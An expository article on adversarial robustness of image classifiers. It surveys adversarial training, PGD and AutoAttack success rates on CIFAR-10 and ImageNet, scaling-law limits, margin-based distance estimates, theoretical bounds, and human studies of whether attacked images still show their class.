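Adversarial training increases the distance between the images and the boundary. Mądry and colleagues described it as a two-level problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss on each training image within the budget, and training finds the parameters that minimise the average of these maximum losses. They ran PGD on each batch of images and trained the network on the results. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

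| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 | Accuracy | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 0% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 36% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 48% |

PGD fools an undefended network on practically every image, but it failed on half of them against the defended network. On MNIST, at the much larger perturbation budget of 0.3, the strongest attack in the paper succeeded on about 10% of images.

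Network size mattered as well as perturbation size. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from clean images. Mądry and colleagues suggest this is because a boundary that stays some distance from every image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

They also plotted accuracy against the budget. The networks were at least as accurate at smaller budgets as at the one used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3, which fits the later figures of 91% at 0.3 and 15% at 0.4. Training had pushed the nearest adversarial example for most digits only slightly beyond the training budget, so an attacker with a slightly larger budget could still come close to total success.

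### The most robust networks since

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a much larger CIFAR-10 network on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then raised this to 75.28% without retraining. They computed each internal feature's average over the training images and made the network replace any value close to that average with the average itself. This removes small variations that carry little information about the class but that an attacker can exploit.

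On ImageNet, where the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, robustness improved with larger models and more training data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. To limit computation, they trained first on small images with a two-step attack, and then only briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network.

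| Network | Budget (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method, 2017 | 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, 500 million images, 2024 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, with MeanSparse, 2024 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| ImageNet, best before 2024 | 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6% | 24% |
| ImageNet, a billion parameters, 2024 | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 15% |

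The 75.28% network was still first on CIFAR-10 in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the RobustBench entries. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in that ℓ∞ ranking dates from after 2024. Their average accuracy is 87.5% on clean images and 53.4% under attack, which corresponds to an attack success rate of about 39%. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack, which corresponds to a success rate of about 36%.

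AutoAttack therefore fails on about four fifths of the images that the best CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly. Some of these images may have adversarial perturbations that AutoAttack misses. MeanSparse in particular flattens the network's response around each feature's average, so the gradient there is zero, which could mislead the attack and account for part of MeanSparse's 1.6-point gain. AutoAttack includes one method that needs no gradients, but it is usually weaker than the gradient-based methods on networks of this kind. Still, no known attack comes close to succeeding on nearly all the images. Even with 12,000 passes per image, Scionis and colleagues' group of attacks stayed within one point of AutoAttack's optimality index under ℓ∞ on all 13 models held out for testing.

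Further progress by scale alone looks expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. Even with perfect synthetic images, the fit predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for their best network. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is only a rough guide, and a better training method would change the constants. If it is right, though, the strongest attacks will always succeed on some images at 8/255, while falling further and further short of 100%.

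### Margin, gradient and dimension

How far is an image from the boundary? To a first approximation, the distance is the margin M divided by the size of its gradient g:

d(x) ≈ M / ‖g‖.

The gradient is measured with the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget, the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget, and the largest absolute entry for an ℓ1 budget. An image is hard to attack when the network separates its class from the others by a wide margin, or when that margin changes slowly as the pixels change. Multiplying all the logits by ten does not make the image harder to attack, because the margin M and its gradient g grow by the same factor.

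The number of pixel values n affects the ℓ∞ distance through the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Suppose M = 2 and the gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 2, spread evenly over all the values. The ℓ2 distance is then 1 for any image size, but the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 2√n, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1/√n.

| Image | Values | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1 | 0.036 | 9.1 |
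| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1 | 0.018 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1 | 0.0026 | 0.7 |

More input values make a small ℓ∞ change more powerful only if the gradient is spread over many of them. If the network relied on the same 50 pixels at every image size, the last two columns would hardly change. Training can also alter the margin and the gradient, so the dimension alone doesn't determine the distance. Wang, Li and colleagues' network takes very large images and still resists changes of 4 grey levels on 85% of those it classifies correctly when unchanged.

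The formula is only an estimate because the gradient changes as the image is perturbed. Replacing the gradient's norm with an upper bound turns the estimate into a guarantee. If the norm is at most K everywhere within distance r of the image, the margin can fall by at most K per unit of distance, so no adversarial example lies closer than M/K, provided that M/K is no more than r. With M = 2 and K = 50, no ℓ∞ change below 0.04, about 10 grey levels, can succeed. Such a proof would show that an attack failed because there was no adversarial example within the allowed distance, not because the attack was too weak to find one. For a large network, it is hard to find a K that is both provable and small enough to be useful, since K has to bound the gradient's norm even at the steepest point in the region.

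### Do small adversarial examples have to exist?

Some theoretical results suggest instead that near-total success is unavoidable. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves limits that hold for any classifier, including humans. It shows that if a class covers at most half of all possible n-by-n-pixel images, most of its members lie near its edge. Changing a number of pixels proportional to n, out of n² in total, is enough to move a large fraction of them out of the class.

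A simple rule shows where the n comes from. It puts a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels in class A if more than half of its 784 pixels are white. A random image has 392 white pixels on average, with a standard deviation of √784/2 = 14. About 95% of all images lie within 28 pixels of an even split, so an attacker can change their class by flipping at most about 28 pixels, or 3.6% of the total. At 224 × 224, the attacker needs at most about 224 pixels, or 0.4%. The theorem means that no other rule can be more robust than this one by more than a constant factor.

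The result depends on counting every possible image equally, and almost all possible images look like television static rather than photographs. A statement about "a large fraction of a class" can therefore be true even if it is false for every photograph. For the human classifier, the paper assumes that people would leave at least half of all images unlabelled, which seems safe. But counted this way, the images people would label are mostly ones with as much noise as a viewer can tolerate, so it is unsurprising that a little more noise makes them unrecognisable.

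Changing 28 pixels of a digit may not count as small, since it is close to JSMA's average of 32 and people can see it. According to the paper, its bounds mean that a change of this size is large enough to hold "meaning", in which case a classifier should respond to it. The theorem is even less informative under ℓ∞. It guarantees a change of constant size when pixels can take arbitrarily fine values, but every ℓ∞ change is at most 1 on the 0–1 scale anyway.

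The theorem may well explain why no classifier can be robust everywhere, but it doesn't predict the success rate on test photographs at 8/255. That rate has fallen from 49% to 20% since 2017, which suggests that training is the more immediate limit on robustness.

### When the picture no longer shows its class

With a large enough perturbation budget, any competent attack reaches 100% success, because it can erase the picture. The success rate is only meaningful while the image still shows its original class, which stops being true at smaller budgets than one might expect.

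The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether it changes what an image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball". One has an ℓ2 change of 24.3 and looks almost the same as the original. The other has a smaller change, 23.2, but shows a strawberry instead of the ball. A network whose output stayed the same under every ℓ2 change up to 24.3 would still label the second image "tennis ball". *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) argues that the same conflict must arise wherever images contain small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

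The same paper cites two earlier findings about ℓ∞ perturbations. A change of 16/255 can be enough to make a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, although random noise of that size doesn't change what the picture shows. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labelers. The 99% success rate on a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method was reached at 32/255, which is larger than both, so some of those successes are probably on images whose original labels are no longer correct.

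People notice the noise before it is strong enough to hide the object. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a user study in which people chose BIM's images over the originals 49.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they saw no difference. With a looser ℓ∞ bound of 0.34, they chose BIM's images only 33.2% of the time.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether attacks at the standard budget of 8/255 can destroy an image's content. They took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack and asked three people to classify the attacked versions. The people got about 64% right on average, 25% lower than for the same images without the attack. GPT-4 got 44% right on the same test. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of these four judges classified it correctly, or if one person did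 with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect turned the object into a different animal or vehicle.

Excluding the 727 images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people correctly classified every image that the network did, their accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the level at which the scaling formula flattens out. That match is suggestive, but all three judges belonged to the research team, and CIFAR-10's tiny pictures are hard to recognize even when unaltered. The count also includes images that the network misclassified before any attack, about 630 based on its clean accuracy.

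The problem is probably worse on robust networks than on ordinary ones. An attack can fool an undefended network with a faint pattern that means nothing to people. A robust network ignores such patterns, so the attack has to make a change that looks like a feature of another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images built against robust networks fooled people more easily.

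Robust networks and people may still draw the line between classes in different places. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet networks with accuracies between 42% and 62% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. Each network agreed with people about half the time, but the average was almost bound to be half because each answer a person could choose came from only one network of the pair. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust networks that weren't involved in making the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

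A network can therefore give an image the same label under every perturbation within the budget, even when some of those perturbations should change the label. It can also change its label for another image when it should not. The usual success rate counts the first case as a failed attack and the second as a successful one, and only a person looking at the images can tell whether either count is fair.
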